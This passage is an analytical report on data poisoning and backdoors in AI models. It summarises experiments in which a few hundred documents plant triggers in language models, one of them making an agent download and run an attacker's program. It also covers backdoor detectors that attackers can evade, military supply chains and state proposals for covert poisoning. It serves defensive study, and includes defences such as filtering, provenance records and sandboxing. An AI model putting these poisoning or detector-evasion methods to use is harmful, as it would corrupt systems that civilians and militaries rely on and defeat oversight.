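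The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with an extract from an ordinary document, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise.

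With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest model had read over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the attacker's share of the largest model's training data was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

Poisoned tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data, poisoning the largest model would have taken 260 million tokens instead of 420,000.

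The result is strong evidence against judging the danger by the percentage of training data that is poisoned, but the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish. Gibberish is easy to notice and much simpler for a model to learn than subtle sabotage. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

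Their smaller experiments extend the finding somewhat. In one, they planted a switch from English to German in a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The same held when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter assistant to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Obeying harmful requests is more dangerous than producing gibberish, but planting that behaviour required access to the fine-tuning data.

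The threshold of 250 documents is also not universal. In experiments with gibberish and a switch to French, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed. The length of the documents probably matters too. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try to poison between 100,000 and a million web pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a training set. But their planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poison than 250 of the documents Souly's team used.

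### More harmful behaviour, and whether later training removes it

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested a much more damaging outcome, in which an agent working on a user's computer downloads and runs an attacker's program when it encounters a trigger. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pre-training set, then put the models through clean fine-tuning and two further kinds of clean training, as a developer would.

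They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
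|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks. The file-path trigger also worked with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. The most effective documents were written like ordinary technical notes and stated as fact that the command belonged with the trigger. In the largest model with the file-path trigger, these notes had a 92.7% success rate, compared with 3.2% for sample conversations showing the behaviour.

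These attacks used about 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the amount to 2,500 documents, or roughly 500,000 tokens, the rare string triggered the command on only 1.4% of prompts, though they tested this in a single training run. So an amount that reliably produces gibberish may produce a harmful action only occasionally, which might still be enough for an attacker who can try many times. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the planted command was always the same. The team did not test subtler sabotage, such as a coding agent that adapts a hidden weakness to each program it writes.

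Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they planted an opinion instead of a triggered command. They trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured name. Pre-training on data with 0.1% poison raised this preference by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

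The difference may lie in what the attackers planted. Fine-tuning can disturb a slight leaning, but a response tied to a trigger may survive because clean data never contain the trigger and so never correct the response. Neither team tested this explanation. In Souly's experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, and how quickly it did so depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. Clean training is therefore worth trying, but a developer can't assume it has worked.

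### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

Poisoning an object detector seems to be harder. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tried it at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and described the work in *AutoDetect*. Military image collections are rarely public, so they gathered 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks from online sources. They added a small coloured patch to some training pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck". An enemy could later put the same patch on a tank or building.

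They fine-tuned two versions of the YOLO detector on the poisoned pictures. With 20% of the pictures poisoned, which they tried on only one version, the attack worked at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, it worked up to 52.2% of the time, but the detector's accuracy score on clean pictures fell from 94.2% to 71.5%, a drop that anyone testing it would notice. The detectors also mislabelled many pictures without the patch, often as frequently as pictures with it. The detectors seem to have learned more from the false labels in general than from the patch, so the result was closer to a general loss of accuracy than to a working backdoor.

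An attacker who can change a fifth or more of a military dataset has already defeated its owner's security. The result is reassuring about this attack but comes from a small collection of mostly ground-level pictures. Carlini and colleagues needed to poison only 1,000 of 400 million pictures to attack a different type of image model, so the amount of poison needed varies greatly with the model and the goal.

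The TNO team also built a tool, AutoDetect, to find patched pictures before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. The network rebuilds ordinary scenes well and unfamiliar patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the error in each small area of a picture and flags the picture if the largest error is unusually high. It scored 0.94 on the military pictures and 0.97 on two large civilian collections, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that it ranks every poisoned picture as more suspicious than every clean one.

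AutoDetect did poorly on small patches. In its standard setting, it did no better than guessing on patches 10 pixels wide in one of the civilian collections. The researchers doubt that such small patches could poison a detector, but in their own tests with 30% of the pictures poisoned, the most successful attack used a patch of that size. AutoDetect also needs some pictures known to be clean. The team used 99, few enough for a person to check by hand.

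### Filtering and provenance

Filtering removes suspicious items before training, when dealing with them takes the least effort. Developers' existing filters were built to find low-quality text, not hostile text. In Graf's simulation, they let through 5.5% of planted comments and 7.2% of genuine ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. The rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

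Filtering is less reliable because an attack can succeed with few poisoned documents. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain, as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The technical notes in Hu's experiment would be particularly hard to catch because they contain no odd formatting and, when the trigger is a file path, no strange string.

Provenance records let a developer judge data by origin as well as content. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously. For image lists, Carlini and colleagues recommend that the maintainer publish each picture's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. A user can then discard any download whose code doesn't match. Six of the collections adopted this after the researchers warned their maintainers.

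Checking hashes stops the expired-domain attack but also rejects pictures with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-saved many of the others. Hashes also offer no protection if a picture was already poisoned when its hash was recorded. For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while editors corrected it. A day's delay would let editors catch about 90% of the bad edits they eventually reverse, compared with 50% after five minutes.

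### Inspecting a finished model

An organisation that downloads a model usually has no training data to filter. This problem motivated TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2019. Research teams built detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report appeared in January 2026.

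Two approaches emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, but Reese and colleagues report that it becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably forces the model into one output. It takes more computing power and works best when the trigger is small and always the same. On the scale used for AutoDetect, inversion methods scored between 0.61 and 1 across 17 rounds of tests, and the best method in most rounds scored above 0.9.

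Four teams achieved a perfect score at detecting backdoors in language models in 2024, but the report still calls large language models a security crisis and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. The test conditions explain much of this apparent contradiction, because the hidden triggers and responses were fixed phrases and each backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and at worst was roughly equal to guessing. A less reliable backdoor could still be useful to an attacker who gets many chances to use it. The programme also did not cover models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

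False alarms were a persistent problem. A clean model may learn a shortcut, such as connecting cows with grass, that behaves much like a planted trigger. The report calls these shortcuts "natural Trojans". Finding one is useful because an attacker could exploit it just as well as a planted trigger, but the finding does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

Later tools have made progress in detecting backdoors in language models. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Those backdoors always produced the same output, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) reported a way to read part of a trigger from a fine-tuned model's parameters. The method worked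 on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but failed both times the attacker trained the backdoor to evade it. As with defences against adversarial examples, a high detection rate is weak evidence until the method has been tested against attacks designed to defeat it.

Searching for triggers can't reveal poisoning that doesn't use one, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out. To find a false medical claim or a tendency to write insecure code, an inspector has to test for that specific fault. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a shared benchmark for detecting backdoors, with about 800 poisoned models of up to 70 billion parameters that inspectors must examine without seeing the training data.

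### Repairing a poisoned model

To remove backdoors, TrojAI's teams tried training the suspect model further, cutting out parts of its network, and training a fresh model to imitate it. These methods can weaken a backdoor, but Reese and colleagues regard removing one completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem. They also found no way to be certain that a repaired model was clean.

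Retraining from scratch is the most reliable remedy if the developer knows which data to leave out, which requires good provenance records. For a large language model, retraining also means paying for the whole training run again. An organisation that downloaded the model usually has neither the data nor the money to retrain it, but can replace the model or go back to a version that predates the poisoning.

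An operator can also limit what a poisoned model can do. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence for agents, since no one can guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before it can do damage. The operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands or require a person to confirm risky ones. These controls work even if nobody finds the backdoor. They are less useful when the harmful output is a mislabelled vehicle or a false medical claim, because it looks like any other answer.

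## How shared models and data carry weaknesses into military and civilian systems

Many people and companies shape a language model before an office worker or a soldier uses it. Journalists, volunteers and anonymous posters write the pages it learns from. A company collects those pages, trains the model and pays contractors to write or grade further examples. A software firm may then build the model into a product, and the customer may fine-tune it or connect it to internal files. A fault can enter at any of these steps, and the people at the end of the chain can rarely inspect the earlier ones. The US military is the best-documented example of an armed force at the end of such a chain.

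### GenAI.mil and Maven

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. It started with a version of Google's Gemini and added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. By then more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the site, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Graham (2026) reported a further increase a few weeks later in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

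The Pentagon cleared its version of Gemini for sensitive but unclassified information, as Lopez explains in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Such a clearance concerns how well the service protects what users type into it, so it does not show that the model's training data were clean. ExecutiveGov notes, in an article promoting a defence conference, that commercial language models learn partly from public information and that GenAI.mil brings those models into the armed forces.

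In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, one official complained to Vincent (2026) that GenAI.mil users could not build agents or give the software access to their inboxes. With those restrictions, a poisoned chatbot on the site could mislead its users but could not send messages or run programs. The restrictions may not last, since the Pentagon was already training sailors to build agents in July 2026.

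The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, is used for much riskier work. It puts intelligence from many sources on one map and helps staff choose targets and the weapons to strike them. All US combatant commands use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

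Maven combines models with different origins. Its vision models label vehicles and other objects in satellite and drone images, and developers often train or fine-tune such models on data chosen for the task. Its language models answer questions and look for patterns in thousands of those detections. They were trained on much broader material, including web text, books and code, and until 2026 they all came from one company, Anthropic. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon moved Maven to other suppliers, and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

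Attackers can also target the data that Maven analyses. Maven is a decision-support system, software that gathers and analyses data to advise commanders, who formally make the decision. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number had since grown considerably. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists social media, material pulled straight from the internet and data bought from companies among the inputs that decision-support systems can use, along with sensor readings and intelligence reports. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that militaries accept this mixture because more data generally makes a system more useful, though also more exposed. A false post in one of these feeds can mislead the system without any change to a model, just as a false document can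 mislead a chatbot that looks it up.

### What is known of other countries

NATO allies have also adopted Maven. Ukraine has a system called Delta, and Israel has used two called Gospel and Lavender to identify targets in Gaza. All four systems draw on many sources of intelligence to support military decisions, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, but they do not necessarily contain the same commercial models. Gospel and Lavender, for instance, are not built on general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

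Accounts of China's military use of AI differ. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe Chinese experiments with decision-support systems, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that both China and Russia are adopting sophisticated ones. Two specialists told Euronews (2026) in March that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military at all. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an army can experiment with software for years before relying on it. Outsiders can't trace a Chinese supply chain as they can parts of the American one. Homeland Security Newswire also mentions reports that Iran used commercial AI models to find American bases. If those reports are right, both sides in the same war were using commercial models.

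### One component, many users

*Data Poisoning Primer*, an INSS memorandum (Hershkovitz, 2026), uses the term "one-to-many" compromise for the danger that one poisoned component could affect the many systems that share it. The component might be a large dataset, a pre-trained model, or a software library for processing data. If several government departments build on one poisoned language model, it could misread visa applications in one department and fraud warnings or emergency alerts in others.

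Common origins also make second opinions less valuable. Lopez presents the three chatbots on GenAI.mil as a chance to get a first, second and third opinion. Suppose that each gives a wrong answer to 5% of questions on some subject. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

of the questions, or one in 8,000. If the errors all come from the same false web pages, the three could be wrong on the same 5%, or one in 20. Real models will fall somewhere between, because companies filter and train differently while collecting much of the same web. Using several suppliers therefore protects the Pentagon well against a fault in one company's model and less well against a fault in the public data.

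A flaw can spread this way without an attacker planting it. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) describes research on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. When a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet or Falun Gong, the share of insecure code in the answers rose by around 50%. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Programmers elsewhere who build on the model inherit the flaw.

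Hershkovitz considers poisoning shared components one of the most realistic ways to compromise national-security systems. The reasoning about how agencies reuse models is sound, but none of the memorandum's main cases shows a military system being compromised this way. The poison would have to get past the developer's filters, survive later training and affect a task that matters to the attacker.

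### What can stop a fault from spreading

Training a model for a specific task blocks some of the ways weaknesses spread. False text on the web is unlikely to change how a vision model labels a tank if engineers trained that model on military images. But engineers seldom train a model from scratch, and a poisoned base model could pass a backdoor to the models built on it.

Combining different sensors, as RAND recommends, also helps, but less so where there is little independent information. Hershkovitz gives the example of software that classifies objects in orbit, which nobody can inspect up close, and warns that a poisoned version might go unnoticed for months. Ground radars and telescopes also track satellites, so the memorandum goes too far in saying that no redundant sensors can check such software, but a misclassified object in orbit would still be harder to catch than a mislabelled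 truck.

Officials mention human checks more than any other protection. Maven's users are supposed to review the labels its vision models produce, and CSIS calls the process quick and straightforward. That speed is also a concern. In exercises, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The 1,000 strikes on the first day against Iran averaged one every 86 seconds. Planners had probably chosen many of those targets in advance, so the average indicates the pace of the strikes but not how long anyone spent on each target. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the policy institute IAPS, warns that such software can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human remains formally in control.

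Human reviewers are more likely to catch a model's error if they can see the original input. An analyst who opens the original drone image may notice that the "military truck" is a bus, but one who reads only a summary has no image to check it against.

### Should armed forces have separate models?

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Their argument starts from traceability, a long-standing requirement that engineers be able to document every part of a military or safety-critical system and its origin, to show that nobody has tampered with the system. Commercial models can't meet this requirement because their data come from across the web and their developers rely on many workers to label examples and grade answers.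 Any of these workers could introduce a backdoor or teach the model badly, on purpose or by accident.

They argue that later precautions would not make up for this. A military customer can fine-tune a commercial model or add safeguards, but attacks made for one model often work on another, and an adversary can practise on the public version of the model that the military has adapted. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

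The argument also concerns privacy. Commercial models are trained on civilians' personal information, and attackers can extract some of it by querying a model repeatedly. An enemy could use this information to find and target people. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want to keep personal data out of commercial models, as well as keeping those models out of military systems.

The Pentagon, by contrast, licenses commercial models, customises them with its own data and builds its own tools only where necessary. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told an audience in September 2026 that it was "a commercial-first organization", Defense One reported. He argued for this approach partly on cost, because a customer who pays for a licence leaves the development to the supplier. He gave no figure for the saving, but a military-only model would need its own data, engineers and computing power, and would have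 far fewer users to share the expense.

Officials also worry about falling behind. Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month or even every week, and that troops would suffer if the Pentagon were tied to one that had not kept up. The official who complained about GenAI.mil said that 20 minutes with a commercial chatbot at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But that gap came mostly from restrictions on what the government version could connect to, so it reflects the effect of security rules more than the quality of a separately trained model.

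Separate models would still be vulnerable, which is the most awkward objection to the insulation argument. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe its answers could still extract data from it. Adversarial examples would also remain a problem, since they need no corrupted data and, as RAND's small experiment suggested, little knowledge of the target. And a military language model would need enormous amounts of text. Taking that text from the web would bring in poisoned data, but without it the model would probably be much less capable.

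The case for insulating military models from commercial models and data is therefore stronger against poisoning than against adversarial examples, and strongest for narrow tasks. An armed force can train a useful vehicle detector on a few hundred thousand checked images and know where each one came from, but nobody can do that for the text used to train a general chatbot. Khlaaf and colleagues leave open whether insulation is feasible, and ask governments to assess whether military-only models can be developed without commercial sources and whether they would be more accurate.

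### Civilian stakes: medicine and electricity

As a health example, Hershkovitz cites a 2018 study showing that small, targeted changes to training data could misdirect a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies from person to person. Too much can cause dangerous bleeding, and too little leaves the patient unprotected against clots.

An invented example shows how a few records can do this. Suppose that 50 patients weigh 60 kg and take 4 mg a day, and another 50 weigh 80 kg and take 6 mg. The software fits a straight line to these records. With average weight 70 kg and average dose 5 mg, the slope of the line is

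slope = Σ(weight − 70)(dose − 5) ÷ Σ(weight − 70)² = 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 mg per kg

Now an attacker adds four false patients, two who weigh 100 kg and take 2 mg and two who weigh 40 kg and take 8 mg. The averages stay the same, but the slope becomes

(1,000 − 360) ÷ (10,000 + 3,600) ≈ 0.047 mg per kg

For a real patient of 40 kg, the model's recommended dose rises from 2 mg to about 3.6 mg, an increase of 80%. The attacker needs fewer than 4% of the records to do this because records far from the average affect the fitted line most. Each of the four values is possible, so a filter that checks them separately would accept them. In practice, doctors would catch many such errors because they test how quickly a warfarin patient's blood clots and adjust the dose. The study was an experiment, and no patient received a wrong dose because of it.

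A similar attack could affect power grids on a larger scale. Operators use machine learning to forecast electricity demand and schedule power stations. Hershkovitz describes how an attacker might corrupt the historical records or sensor readings behind these forecasts. If the forecast is too low, the grid may run short during a heatwave. If it is too high, operators may schedule too much generation, which can disturb the grid's frequency and voltage and trigger automatic shutdowns. Either error would look like the normal loss of accuracy as a model ages. Military bases often draw power from the same grid as hospitals, so an attack on a civilian forecasting model could affect the armed forces even if they used no commercial AI themselves. However, grid operators keep reserves for bad forecasts, and the memorandum describes the attack only as a possibility.

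### What has happened outside the laboratory

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the clearest confirmed attack. The company designed it to learn from the people who talked to it and released it on Twitter in March 2016. Users fed it racist and abusive material, and it began to post such material itself. Microsoft withdrew it within a day and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed, so only part of the episode was data poisoning. The harm was public and embarrassing, but nobody measured it.

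The Pravda network, a larger and more deliberate operation, has spread pro-Russian propaganda since April 2022 through about 150 websites aimed at 49 countries. It mostly recycles Russian state media and Telegram posts. The Ukrainian Week reports that it published more than three million items in one year, far more than its small readership would seem to justify. One explanation is that the material is meant for the programs that collect text for search engines and AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist for the Kremlin, has said that promoting Russian narratives can change AI worldwide.

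Studies disagree about how often chatbots repeat false claims spread by the Pravda network. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of these claims. It presented each claim in three ways, including leading questions and requests to write the false story, for a total of 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 33% of the answers, and 56 answers linked to Pravda articles. Later that year Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed.

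The two figures are less contradictory than they seem, because chatbots repeat falsehoods more often when asked to write a false story than when asked a neutral question. NewsGuard's 33% is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. Alyukov and colleagues found that the references clustered around subjects on which reputable outlets had published little. They concluded that the chatbots had searched the web and found nothing better, not that the network had poisoned their training. A link to a live Pravda page fits that explanation, since it shows that the chatbot looked the page up. The Ukrainian Week states that many of the network's articles entered training datasets, which is plausible, but it offers no evidence that they changed a model. Pravda is a confirmed propaganda campaign with a measurable effect on some chatbot answers, but there is no proof that it succeeded in poisoning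 training data or affected what people believe or do.

Some artists poison data to defend their work. Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns, for example, that a dog looks like a cat. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt what a popular generator produced for a given word. People downloaded the tool about 250,000 times in its first five days. Its companion, Glaze, has the more modest aim of stopping a model from imitating an artist's style. Artists use Nightshade openly, but there is no public evidence that it has damaged a commercial model. In 2025 other researchers built a program, LightShed, that detected nearly all of the altered pictures and could remove the changes.

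Poison Fountain, a campaign that *The Register* reported in January 2026, is more hostile. Its anonymous organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and ask website owners to add links that lead AI companies' web crawlers to pages of program code with subtle errors. The organisers were encouraged by the experiments in which 250 documents created a backdoor, but those documents trained a model to give one fixed response to one trigger. The campaign's assorted faulty code has no trigger and would be mixed with a huge amount of working code, so it should take far more material to have an effect. The campaign is a confirmed attempt to poison models, but no effect has been demonstrated.

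Surveys suggest that attacks are much more common than this short list implies. The Ukrainian Week cites a 2025 survey in which 26% of organisations in the United States and Britain said they had faced data poisoning. This figure does not show how many were harmed, because poisoning is difficult to detect and respondents may have counted failed attempts or ordinary bad data. None of the best-known cases has a documented link to an injury, a measured financial loss or the failure of a military system.

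### A near miss without an attacker

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese cargo ship, though no one is known to have attacked the model. A US special operations analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. It combined secret intercepts with public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format and sent it up the chain of command, where commanders took it for an ordinary report. Boarding teams were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely, discovered that a chatbot had supplied the central claim, and stopped the operation.

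CNN first reported the story on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, one of whom said the false report "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may be small, because a former senior official described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones (Hindustan Times, *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*).

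Human checks eventually caught the error, but only after it had passed the analyst and the commanders who acted on the report. The standard format had hidden where the claim came from. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had occurred before and the US armed forces had no common guidelines for catching them in targeting work.

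A deliberate attack could follow the same path and be harder to stop. In this case, officials checked the report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. If an adversary had planted a forged manifest for the chatbot to find, they might have found the same forgery when checking the report and taken it as confirmation.

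## Why states might use these attacks, and the case for restraint

When an army relies on AI to find targets, its enemy gains a reason to attack the AI. Misleading the software may cost less than destroying the sensors and weapons around it, and the victim may never learn who did it. But the attack can also endanger civilians, provoke retaliation and make a crisis harder to control.

### What an attacker stands to gain

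The most direct benefit of these attacks is making an enemy weapon misidentify its targets or an enemy vehicle drive off course. Lohn also gives a hypothetical example from far behind the front line, in which a manufacturer's ordering software learns from past demand. An adversary alters the records so that the software sends Syria half its usual oil for tanks in the month after more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan. The adversary can then cause a shortage by having extra screws sent to Kazakhstan.

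These attacks can take little effort to compute, but delivering them is usually harder. Lohn's team produced many versions of the altered "triceratops" photograph in one afternoon, each with no more than 20 lines of code. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* argues more generally that attacking an AI system often takes less skill and money than building one. But Zhang and colleagues, including Lohn, later judged many attacks for hiding objects impractical in the field, partly because the attacker would need to know so much.

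Deniability is a second attraction. Kunertova (2026) points out in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that complex military software fails on its own, so the victim may struggle to tell sabotage from a malfunction. An attacker may also gain from suspicion alone. If officers who use Maven stopped trusting it after a few unexplained errors, they would have to bring back many of the staff it replaced or work more slowly.

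### A proposal for covert poisoning

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues for exploiting these advantages. Conti wants the United States to poison the training data of military AI in countries such as China and Russia, including in peacetime, so that the AI performs badly in a later war. An enemy drone might then fail to recognise American vehicles. Conti proposes doing this as covert action, the US legal category for operations abroad that the government does not acknowledge. The president must formally approve such operations, and Congress must be notified.

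Conti suggests adding small distortions over a long period, or planting a backdoor, because both are harder to detect. Either hackers or spies could deliver the poisoned data. Conti thinks the surest method would be to recruit an engineer on the other side, though this would also be the hardest and riskiest to arrange.

According to Conti, poisoning costs the attacker little, while the victim has to spend heavily to look for it. The article gives no figures, and the claim fits some methods better than others. The cheapest attacks tend to be the least precise. Buying lapsed web domains to poison a public image collection is cheap, for example, but it affects everyone who trains on that collection. Poisoning only a military model probably takes an insider or a break-in, neither of which is cheap.

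Conti argues that poisoning would make misidentification more likely but would not guarantee it, and that much of the benefit would come from commanders losing confidence in the system and hesitating or going back to slower human decisions.

Conti also concedes serious risks. Rivals could do the same to the United States, which is especially exposed because its military systems draw on open-source, commercial and foreign data. An enemy might keep using a damaged system that was still destructive. If that system killed civilians, the enemy could blame Washington, particularly after finding signs of tampering. Such operations could also weaken trust in AI around the world. Conti still thinks protecting American troops justifies the operations if they are carried out with legal authority, discipline and ethical oversight.

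Like Conti, the C4ISRNET opinion article *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for such measures. It includes polluting large language models among four ways to counter Chinese AI. Neither article represents US policy.

### Interest in China, Russia and NATO

Chinese military writers openly discuss similar methods, which they call "counter-AI warfare". Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a concept that PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, published in May 2025. The concept divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends attacking all three at once. Troops would corrupt the data and disguise vehicles' heat and radar signatures, craft inputs that exploit weaknesses in the algorithms, and attack data centres or flood the area with electromagnetic noise.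 A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks among the available techniques.

Chinese forces are known to have practised a more traditional kind of deception. In an exercise in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The decoys fooled the other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and that side gave away its own positions by firing at them. The umpires ruled that it had lost more than half its artillery units. This is good evidence that China prepares to deceive AI through its sensors, but it does not show that China has poisoned a foreign military model.

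An earlier article in PLA Daily (2021) connects these ideas to the Second World War. The Allies disguised their plan to land in Normandy by flying twice as many reconnaissance missions over the Calais area as over Normandy, and dropping twice the tonnage of bombs there. The article predicts that such deception will continue in peace as well as war, and that machines will deceive machines. However, its main advice is defensive, which is that Chinese officers should check data against several sources. China's Ministry of State Security also warned in April 2026 that data poisoning could involve espionage and threaten national security, and told AI operators to verify and trace their data, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*.

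Taiwan has its own reasons to look for inexpensive ways to weaken Chinese forces. 張's *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, published in a Taiwanese navy journal, recommends polluting data and using tactical deception to undermine the AI China uses to plan and rehearse operations.

There is less public evidence about Russia. The Pravda network's known effects are on civilian chatbots. Jamming satellite navigation and communications in the Ukraine war can deprive AI-enabled weapons of data, but doing so does not require knowledge of the model.

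NATO's published work concentrates on defence. For a joint study by NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kunertova asked experts how an adversary would most likely attack the alliance's military AI. They named blinding sensors, spreading misinformation that the software cannot fit into a pattern, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. The study mentions poisoning a training set elsewhere as a possible attack, but it was not one of these four. The experts also considered people more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, because an enemy can trick or manipulate them.

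### Costs that return to the attacker

Lohn concluded in 2020 that the benefits of attacking machine-learning systems often do not outweigh the drawbacks. The United States was among the countries likely to gain most from AI, so it also had the most to lose if attacks on AI became normal. Lohn accepted that adversaries would make their own decisions and that states might ignore a norm against these attacks during a war, but still thought it worth setting clearer limits on attacks against civilian systems and critical infrastructure.

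Any country that depends on AI is vulnerable to retaliation in kind, and the Chinese ministry's warning suggests that Beijing also feels exposed. This shared vulnerability gives both sides a reason to hold back, but not a strong one if each expects the other to cheat in secret. An article in PLA Daily (2020) treats breaking into potential enemies' systems as normal and warns that AI remains fragile when its data are poisoned. Preparing to attack can also weaken a country's own defences, because a government that plans to exploit a flaw has a reason not to warn its suppliers about it.

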